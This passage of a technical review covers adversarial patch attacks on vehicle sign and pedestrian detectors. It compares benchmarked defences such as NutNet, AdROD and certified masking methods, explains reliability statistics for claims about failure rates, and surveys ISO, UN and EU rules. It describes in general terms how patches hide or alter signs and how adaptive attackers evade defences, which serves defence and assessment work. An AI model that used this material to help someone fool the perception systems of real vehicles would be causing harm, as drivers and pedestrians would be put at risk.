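A patch is confined to one region, so software can try to find it and mask it before the detector runs. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a trained network to outline the patch. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) smooths regions where pixel values change abruptly, and Jedi looks for regions with unusually high entropy, meaning their pixels are hard to predict. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that do not resemble normal images.

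Each defence was first tested under conditions its designers chose. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under the same conditions, using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. They made 94 patches with full access to the detectors but not to the defences, and applied them to photographs of people, for a total of 94,000 images. The table gives the average precision for detecting people, both as the mean over all detectors and patches and as the lowest result for any combination of detector and patch.

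| Defence | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | Not given |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The three leading defences perform almost equally well on average but very differently in their worst cases. NutNet takes roughly 70 milliseconds per image, while PAD relies on a large segmentation model and takes about 30 seconds, which is too slow for use in a moving car.

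The ranking of defences changes with almost every test condition. NAPGuard locates patches far more accurately than NutNet, yet NutNet restores more of the hidden people, because a detector may still miss a person after the patch has been painted over exactly. On YOLOv7, however, NAPGuard scored 77.7 and NutNet 63.7, slightly worse than the 65.1 scored with no defence. PAD dropped behind many of the others when Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them from up to 9 metres away, because it tended to wrongly identify people as patches and erase them.

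Adaptive attacks changed the ranking of the defences again. SAC was easy to defeat, and a smoother patch was enough to get past LGS. Jedi held up better because it detects patches by their high entropy, and lowering a patch's entropy to evade detection also makes the patch less effective. PAD also stayed fairly robust, but Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of computing gradients through its large model, so the result is only weak evidence that no effective patch exists.

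Defences that learn what patches look like depend heavily on their training examples. SAC scored 4.2 against one pattern, AdvCloak, and 71.3 after it was retrained on the benchmark's patches, which did not include AdvCloak. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 against the same pattern after retraining.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, SAC cut the success rate of a square patch on people from 59 to 12 percent. The success rates of four stop-sign patches were the same with and without SAC, so it apparently never removed them.

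### A new set of detectors for every frame

An attacker can only optimise a pattern against a detector that stays the same. AdROD, by Wu and colleagues, therefore generates slightly different detectors for each frame. A small network turns random numbers into changes to the weights of a standard YOLO detector:

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

Here $\Theta$ is the original table of weights in one layer, and $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables. For a 256 by 256 layer, the program generates 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This keeps the generating network at about 10 million parameters, compared with 635 million if it produced every weight.

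The same random numbers also determine how the program shuffles the pixels within each 4-by-4 block, and training enables the generated detectors to process images shuffled this way. On photographs of stop signs with a patch from SysAdv, the attack designed around braking distance, new weights alone reduced the attack's success rate from 71 to 61 percent, shuffling alone reduced it to 50 percent, and both together reduced it to about 20 percent.

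AdROD uses disagreement among ten detectors to decide which low-confidence boxes to keep, because accepting every box that any of them reports would cause many false alarms. It keeps the confident boxes, plus the ten low-confidence candidates whose scores have the highest variance, and merges them with the original detector's output. For example, if five detectors gave an attacked stop sign an objectness score of 0.8 and five gave it 0.1, the variance would be 0.12, while a shadow that all ten scored between 0.3 and 0.4 would have a variance of at most 0.0025. Ordinary accuracy falls only from 56.2 to 54.1 mAP.

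The main drawback is slower detection. On a computer built for vehicles and robots, the plain detector processes 66.9 frames per second, but running ten generated detectors on every frame reduces this to 5.4. A car at 30 mph then travels 2.5 metres between frames instead of 20 centimetres.

The on-demand mode avoids most of this. A tracker follows each object the plain detector has found. An object that drives away shrinks before it disappears, whereas an attacked sign vanishes at nearly full size. If a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD starts generating detectors one at a time and stops as soon as one finds the object again. This mode runs at 68.7 frames per second when nothing is wrong (no slower than the plain detector, within measurement error) and averages 13.9 under attack.

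In the drive towards a printed SysAdv patch described earlier, the attack succeeded in an average of 2.5 percent of frames when all ten detectors ran continuously and 5.8 percent in the on-demand mode. Other tests were harder:

| Test on stop signs | No defence | Continuous | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive at 20 km/h, first patch | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Drive at 20 km/h, second patch | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
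| Digital patch, attacker unaware of AdROD | 72.8% | 19.5% | Not tested |
| Digital patch, attacker aware of AdROD | 62.1% | 25.7% | Not tested |

The drives were part of a security challenge run by a third party and used a wide-angle camera, which made the sign look smaller. The percentages are consistent with samples of 29 and 32 frames, about three seconds of video each, so they are rough estimates.

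In the last row, the attacker knew everything except the random numbers that AdROD would draw, and optimised the patch against the original detector and sample detectors from the same generator. The highest success rate of any such attack was 25.7 percent. This test is much better evidence than one with old patches, but the attack may not have been as strong as possible. When the attacker used ten sample detectors instead of two, which should have given a better picture of the defence, the patch's success rate fell from 62 to 22 percent even against the undefended detector. The optimisation was evidently working poorly, and an attacker with more computing time might do better.

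Wu and colleagues also connected AdROD to a simulated car that had to stop at an attacked sign. The car made every stop at speeds up to 35 km/h in both modes. At 40 km/h it still made every stop in continuous mode but occasionally missed one in on-demand mode, because the sign was in view for too few frames to establish a track. The on-demand mode can also fail at any speed if the patch already works when the sign first comes into view, because there is then no tracked sign to disappear. AdROD does not defend against false signs.

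### Checking consistency over time and context

AdROD's trigger is a consistency check, and the sign memory of some production cars acts as one unintentionally. Other checks leave the detector unchanged and are meant to raise an alarm when its input or behaviour looks wrong.

Sahu and colleagues built AD², an alarm for end-to-end driving systems that compares the overlapping views of three cameras across two successive moments. In simulation it correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as blur, electromagnetic interference or ghost objects, taking 0.16 milliseconds per check. But it had been trained on these three attacks. A method trained only on normal images recognised the blur but did little better than chance on the other two, which suggests that unfamiliar attacks are hard to detect. The group did not test an attacker who knew about AD², though it argues that such an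 attacker would struggle to shape sound waves or interference precisely enough. A printed patch poses a different problem, because it is a real object that every camera records consistently.

Some researchers have hoped that explanation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer, would look different under attack. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026) tested this with a method called NoiseCAM on a small convolutional classifier of German traffic signs. NoiseCAM was right in 52 to 53 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. As the perturbations got stronger, the share of attacks it detected fell from 45 to 32 percent. The maps for attacked signs mostly still highlighted the sign.

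A plain check of the classifier's confidence separated attacked from normal images much better than NoiseCAM did. Given one of each at random, it ranked the attacked image as more suspicious about 80 percent of the time, compared with 52 or 53 percent for NoiseCAM. It caught over 90 percent of attacks but also raised many false alarms. The images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, so explanation maps might work better on larger ones. Even then, a driving system would need a very low rate of false alarms, because at 30 frames per second a rate of 1 percent means 18 a minute.

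### Certified methods

A certified method comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can push the result below some level. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) gives the general form. For an image $x$ with correct answer $y$, let $S$ be the set of all images that an attacker can produce by placing any content in any permitted patch region. The proof establishes a bound $\tau$ on the quality $\rho$ of the defended model $F$:

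$$\rho\big(F(x'),\,y\big) \ge \tau \qquad \text{for every } x' \in S$$

No later adaptive attack can break the bound as long as the attacker keeps to the permitted regions, because $S$ includes patches that nobody has invented yet.

Many of these proofs rely on masking. If an image is 224 pixels wide and a square patch is at most 32 pixels wide, a six-by-six grid of overlapping 64-pixel square masks, starting every 33 pixels, ensures that at least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever it is. The model's answer for the copy with that mask cannot depend on the patch. If the model is right for every masked copy of the clean image, any patch that causes a wrong answer for the unmasked image also causes a disagreement with at least one masked copy, so the system can raise an alarm. The system may still be unable to recover the right answer, because the patch remains visible in other copies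 and may control their answers. One proof of recovery requires the model to be right when any two masks are applied together, which means 630 pairs here. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the number of calculations this takes for classifiers, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

Certificates weaken as the patch grows. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), earlier methods for classifiers could not certify any ImageNet photographs once the patch reached 96 pixels across, about a quarter of the image. A sticker takes up more of the camera image as the car approaches. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 30-centimetre sticker exceeds a limit of 32 pixels once the car is within about 9 metres.

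The weaker guarantee is that every harmful patched version of a certified image raises an alarm. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) extend this guarantee to images that the model gets wrong even without a patch.

DetectorGuard extended certified defences against adversarial patches to object detectors. It uses a robust classifier to look for signs of an object and compares them with the boxes from an ordinary detector. Signs of an object without a matching box trigger an alarm. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard as almost as accurate on clean images as ordinary detectors. The guarantee covers only hiding attacks, and only objects that pass the certification test. ObjectSeeker, a later method, runs the detector on many masked copies of the image. Wu and colleagues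 measured its accuracy on clean images at 55.7 mAP, compared with 56.2 for the detector alone, but it took 97 times as long. On their computer that would be about one and a half seconds per frame, in which a car at 30 mph travels 19 metres.

The defences with guarantees do not perform well on average. With one patch per image and YOLOv3 as the detector, Zheng and colleagues measured 69.2 for ObjectSeeker and 68.5 for DetectorGuard, compared with 87.4 for NutNet, which has no guarantee. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the three strongest stop-sign patch attacks succeeded against ObjectSeeker in 60 to 76 percent of images. This does not contradict its guarantee, because a mask that covers a large patch on a sign also covers much of the sign, and the guarantee does not apply to objects that the detector cannot find under the mask.

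Li and colleagues found that certified detectors withstood only tiny perturbations when these were spread over the whole image. One such method, randomised smoothing, combines the detector's outputs over many noisy copies of the image, which takes thousands of runs per frame according to Wang and colleagues. *LipSSD* offers no certificate, because steps such as non-maximum suppression make it hard to prove a bound on the final boxes.

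### What researchers have tested on a moving vehicle

Of these defences, AdROD has the most realistic evidence, since it includes footage from vehicles approaching printed signs. But the fastest drive was at 20 km/h. Wu and colleagues also received the recordings afterwards, so the defended detector never controlled a real car, and they tested whether a car would stop in time only in simulation. The printed patches in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark were photographed with a phone, ARMOR's camera was fixed above a street, and AD² has run only in simulation.

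None of these studies tested a defended car in traffic, at night or in rain, or measured how often a defence raises a false alarm over thousands of kilometres of normal driving. None tested a defended detector by driving it past false signs, which have deceived production cars.

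## What the evidence does to a claim of reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function under stated conditions for a stated time or distance. A usable claim about stop signs might read: in daylight on dry roads, the car recognises a stop sign in time to stop in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches. If each approach fails independently with probability $p$, the probability of completing $n$ approaches without a failure is

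$$R(n) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

A car that meets ten stop signs a day makes 3,650 approaches a year. At one failure per 1,000 approaches, it has a 2.6 percent chance of missing no signs that year. At one failure per million, the chance is 99.6 percent. Developers have to infer the failure rate $p$ from tests, and adversarial inputs undermine several steps of that inference.

### What a run of successes proves

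Suppose a car makes $N$ approaches in a test and recognises the sign every time. The chance of such a run is $(1-p)^N$. The upper limit on $p$, at 95 percent confidence, is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a detector completes $N$ independent approaches without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/N$, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −3.0. A test of 3,000 approaches without a failure therefore supports a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes 3 million approaches without a failure, or more than eight years for 100 test cars making ten approaches a day each. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/N$.

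This calculation assumes that the test approaches are a random sample of the approaches the car will make later. Let $q$ be the share of approaches on which the sign carries an adversarial pattern, $p_0$ the failure probability at ordinary signs and $p_a$ the failure probability at altered ones. The overall rate is

$$p = (1-q)\,p_0 + q\,p_a$$

If every sign in the test was ordinary, the limit of $3/N$ applies only to $p_0$. Testing on public roads hardly helps, because even if one approach in 10,000 involved an altered sign, a test of 3,000 approaches would have only a 26 percent chance of including one. $q$ can also change without any change to the car. Someone with stickers can raise it from 0 to 1 at a particular junction overnight, and the failure rate there becomes $p_a$.

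Adding altered signs to the test does not solve this. If the car passes 3,000 approaches to signs with published patterns, the limit holds only for those patterns, and an attacker can compute a new one. The result may also depend on the time of day. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that headlights activate at night and that have no effect by day, so every approach to such a sign would count as a success in a daytime test. Certified methods avoid the problem for the images and objects that pass certification, because their proofs cover every patch up to a stated size.

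A high benchmark score does not show that a detector will withstand attack. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Gao attacked a version of Faster R-CNN that scored 90.6 mAP on a German road-sign benchmark. The attack used only the detector's labels and confidence scores. Gao altered 200 photographs over ten rounds and compared the results with the detector's own output on the originals. Of 2,626 results, 60 percent were still correct and 38 percent were missed signs. Unguided changes of the same average size did much less damage. The results include ten successive versions of each photograph, so they represent far fewer than 2,626 independent trials, but the gap between the benchmark score and the result under attack is too large to be sampling error.

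### Failures that happen together

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining two channels, such as a camera and a lidar, so that an error in one is harmless unless the other fails too. For channels A and B,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails})$$

The last term is the probability that B fails when A has failed. If each channel fails once in 1,000 approaches and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million approaches. If fog causes many of the failures, so that B fails in a tenth of the cases where A does, both fail together once in 10,000 approaches, a hundred times as often. If a single pattern defeats both channels, the last term is close to 1 wherever that pattern appears.

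Assuming independence also greatly reduces the testing required. A developer can test each channel on 3,000 approaches, 6,000 in total, and multiply the two limits. Demonstrating the same rate by testing the pair directly takes 3 million approaches. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to assume independence and will rarely have enough data to check it.

Attackers can search for patterns that make both sensors fail at once. Gupta and Passerone cite a printed shape that hid pedestrians from visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time. They also cite an attack that makes false lidar data consistent with the camera image. Its designers tested it on five models covering three ways of combining the two sensors. A second sensor still makes attacks harder, since attacks like these take more skill and equipment than a sticker, but it doesn't justify multiplying the two failure rates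 to estimate how often both will fail.

Cars of the same model also share failures. Suppose 10,000 vehicles a day pass a stop sign, and 500 of them are the same model with the same software. If that model misses one ordinary sign in 1,000, one of these cars misses this sign every two days on average. If someone puts up a pattern that makes the model miss the sign on 90 percent of approaches, about 450 of these cars miss it every day until the pattern is removed.

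This barely changes the fleet's average miss rate. If 200,000 such cars each meet ten stop signs a day, they make 2 million approaches and miss about 2,000 signs daily without any attack. The altered sign raises the daily total to about 2,450 and the miss rate from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. At the junction with the altered sign, the miss rate rises 900-fold, to 90 percent. The 90 percent is an assumption, but a similar rate is plausible for a susceptible model because, in tests on production cars, each pattern either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. In a car with driver assistance, an attentive driver would still stop.

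Human errors don't accumulate in this way, because one tired driver who misses a sign doesn't cause the next 450 to miss it. But a manufacturer that learns of the pattern can correct every car with one software update.

### Confident errors

Many safeguards rely on the detector's confidence. If its confidence in a sign reading is below 0.5, a system might ignore the reading, slow down or alert the driver. This works fairly well in ordinary conditions, because glare and distance tend to lower the confidence score. If 10 readings in 1,000 are wrong and the check rejects 9 of them, one error gets through.

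An attacker who wants a car to read a speed limit of 30 as 80 computes a pattern that raises the detector's score for 80, which both causes the misreading and gets it past a confidence check. A hiding attack leaves no score to check, because the detector's output is the same as for a road without a sign. A confidence check can still catch attacks that happen to lower the score.

High confidence can also cause a system to overrule a sensor or map that is right. Suppose a car combines its camera with a map, and the limit can only be 30 or 80. The map gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of 30. The camera, looking at an altered sign, gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of 80. If the software treats the two as independent and considers both limits equally likely beforehand, the combined odds are

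$$\frac{99}{1} \times \frac{1}{9} = 11$$

in favour of 80, or a probability of about 92 percent. Had the camera reported a confidence of only 60 percent in 80, the combined probability of 80 would have been 14 percent and the map would have prevailed. Combining sources by confidence works only if the confidence is accurate in the conditions at hand, and developers measure that accuracy on ordinary images.

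### The case that attacks hardly matter

There are good reasons to regard adversarial vulnerability as a minor problem. Investigators have not publicly traced any crash to an adversarial pattern, and covering a stop sign with a bag is an easier way to cause one. Human drivers also misread signs. Most of the patterns that fooled research models failed on production cars, where trackers, sign memory and human drivers compensate for many of a detector's errors.

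Some of these points concern security (how much harm people are likely to do on purpose), and others concern reliability (whether the car does its job under the stated conditions).

The rarity of attackers mainly matters for security, but it also matters for reliability when the claim is an average. If one approach in 10 million involves an altered sign and the car always fails there, attacks add one failure in 10 million approaches. That is negligible if the claimed failure rate is one in 1,000, but it leaves no room for other failures if the claimed rate is one in 10 million. A driverless car may need a claim that strict. Attackers also copy what works, so a low number of past attacks is poor evidence about the future, and formulas like $3/N$ do not apply.

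The argument from simpler sabotage is entirely about security. If a bag over a sign does as much harm as a computed sticker, the sticker adds little to the danger. The argument is weaker where a pattern does something a bag cannot, such as affecting one model of car while other traffic behaves normally. A person can also wear a pattern or put it on their own vehicle, and there is no equally simple way to make a detector miss a pedestrian or car that people can still see.

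A car that drives past a legible stop sign has failed, even if the attacker had easier ways to cause the same failure. The existence of easier attacks therefore does not make the detector more reliable. The argument is more useful as a design rule, because a car that handles missing signs well, for example by using a map, would also handle many hidden ones.

Human error provides a standard for judging a car's reliability. If drivers missed one stop sign in 500 and a car missed one in 1,000, the car would be better on average, even allowing for an occasional attack. But a better average would not make an error acceptable on a sign that everyone can read.

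The strongest answer to the reliability problem is that the claim concerns the car, not its detector, and complete systems tolerate errors. The test should therefore count approaches by the whole car. By that measure, the published hiding attacks mostly failed on production cars. But in simulation, patterns redesigned around the braking distance usually made the car fail to stop where it should, so a system that tolerates a detector's ordinary errors may not tolerate errors that someone has deliberately timed.

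### Standards that divide the problem

Carmakers work with several safety standards, and an altered sign doesn't fit neatly into any of the older ones. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, but a detector that misses a stickered sign is running as built. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that perform too poorly to be safe even without a fault, such as a camera blinded by the sun. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity and has engineers rate each threat by how feasible the attack is and how much harm it could do.

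A stickered sign involves both a limit in the detector's performance and a deliberate act. A safety team working on ISO 21448 may leave it to the security engineers, who may be concentrating on intrusions into the car's computers. The rarity of attackers and the ease of simpler sabotage should lower the threat's priority in the security rating, but not the failure rate that the safety team reports.

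These standards also predate most guidance on learned components. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) found no specific guidelines for AI in any of the three. ISO/PAS 8800, then still a draft, came out in December 2024 and extends the safety standards to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional kind of ISO document, and like the others it is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

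### Vehicle approval rules

In the countries that apply it, UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks from a vehicle's development to its decommissioning. Gao, whose thesis had support from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, found that the regulation gives only limited coverage to attacks on sensors, in one group of threats and one countermeasure in an annex. Recent proposals to amend the regulation concern other matters, such as vehicles that several companies build in stages, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*.

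Gao found similar gaps in the UN rules for automated lane keeping and in the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The EU rules may have changed since Gao's review, because the current consolidated version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) dates from March 2026.

The largest recent change came on 24 June 2026, when the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and a Global Technical Regulation, which is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

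The binding text, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected entry into force within about a month of the June vote. In the United States, each step depends on domestic rulemaking (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026), and no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026.

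Under the new rules, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this in a safety case, a structured document of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority or assessor reviews. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on this document, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

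This approach leaves much to the assessor. No fixed test with altered signs will catch a weak detector, so the assessor has to judge whether the test approaches represent the road and whether the redundant channels fail independently. Manufacturers must also cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Altered stop signs are hard to call unforeseeable, since researchers have been publishing them since 2017, but manufacturers and authorities could disagree about how capable an attacker to assume. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), guidance meant to help them apply the rules consistently was still a draft, due before the responsible working party in September.

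Monitoring after sale should reveal failures that cause a collision or an emergency stop. It is less likely to reveal a hidden sign at a quiet junction, because nothing prompts a car to record an event if it never detected the sign. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning but not a "definitive validation of this technology".

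The new rules also leave out ordinary driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech. Convolutional detectors are best established in driver assistance, and researchers have fooled such systems on production cars.

### The EU AI Act stops short of cars

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The threats that developers must address where appropriate include inputs designed to make a model err. Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* points out that many AI systems in cars are likely to count as high-risk because they are safety components.

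However, Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to detectors in motor vehicles. The Act lists the vehicle safety regulation in Section B of *Annex I*, and *Article 2* exempts products in that section from nearly all the Act's provisions. The few that still apply include the rule on classification and instructions to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account in future vehicle rules. The European Commission therefore has a reason to write a robustness requirement for cars, but the Act does not itself impose one on manufacturers.

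A roadside camera may face stricter rules than the cars it films. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic, and such stand-alone systems must comply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original deadline was August 2026. A camera that only counts vehicles or reads number plates for billing would probably not be classed as a safety component.

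The Act treats aviation indirectly, as it does cars. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) adds that the Act's requirements "shall be taken into account" in certain later rules on AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's non-binding 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists a crew or works alongside it. In November 2025, the agency proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

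Established European rail standards set tolerable failure rates but were written for conventional electronics and software. Testing cannot demonstrate the strictest rate, about one failure in 100,000 years, because by the $3/N$ rule that would take 300,000 years of running without a failure, or 300 years with 1,000 trains. Engineers normally justify such rates by analysing the design, including every way a component can fail, but nobody can yet do this for a large neural network.

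### Turning a requirement into a test

Alagarswamy and colleagues, from the supplier ZF, the German cybersecurity agency BSI and a testing company, wrote 50 audit requirements for AI in vehicles. They then tried three of them on a ResNet-18 classifier trained on 43 classes of German traffic signs. They left out the detector that would normally find the sign first.

For each requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the procedure, and gives a verdict. The requirement most relevant to attacks is that performance must stay within an "allowed worst-case error". The team highly recommends this requirement at all four risk levels of ISO 26262. To make it testable, they chose heavy rain as the worst case and required more than 90 percent of signs to be classified correctly. They then repeated the test with a digital attack in place of the rain.

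| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 2,580 images with simulated heavy rain | 79% correct | Fail |
| Worst-case error | Digital attack | 21% correct | Fail |
| Independent training and test data | Inspection of documents and code | Separate sets | Pass |
| Explainable decisions | Maps of influential regions, 60 images per class | Centre of the image most influential | Pass |

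With 2,580 images, the sampling error on the 79 percent result in rain is only about 1.6 percentage points either way, so the classifier would miss the 90 percent threshold again on a similar set. The team presents that threshold only as an example, and it may not be the right one. The 79 percent is also a rate per image, not per approach.

The attack result is harder to interpret because the paper gives the size of the attack only as a perturbation budget of 0.3. If each colour value may move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is almost ten times the common limit of 8/255 and easy to notice. If 0.3 is the Euclidean length of the change over all pixels, the change is much fainter than that limit allows, and the classifier is far weaker than the first reading suggests. A usable requirement has to specify how the budget is measured, how many steps the attack takes and whether it adapts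 to any defence.

Passing the two checks offers little reassurance. The separate test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so they measure performance only in the conditions sampled during collection. The maps looked right for a network that an attack reduced to 21 percent, and in other experiments similar maps changed little when a sign was attacked.

Alagarswamy and colleagues consider physical attacks a larger threat than digital ones and more important to test. A physical version for a whole car could give a skilled tester full access to the detector and a stated amount of computing time, and require that the tester find no sticker that covers less than a tenth of a stop sign and makes the car miss the sign at 50 km/h. If the tester finds none, the result is evidence of how much effort an attack takes, and it belongs in the safety case next to the $3/N$ limit for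 ordinary signs. Multiplying or averaging the two would make no sense, because only the $3/N$ limit is a probability.
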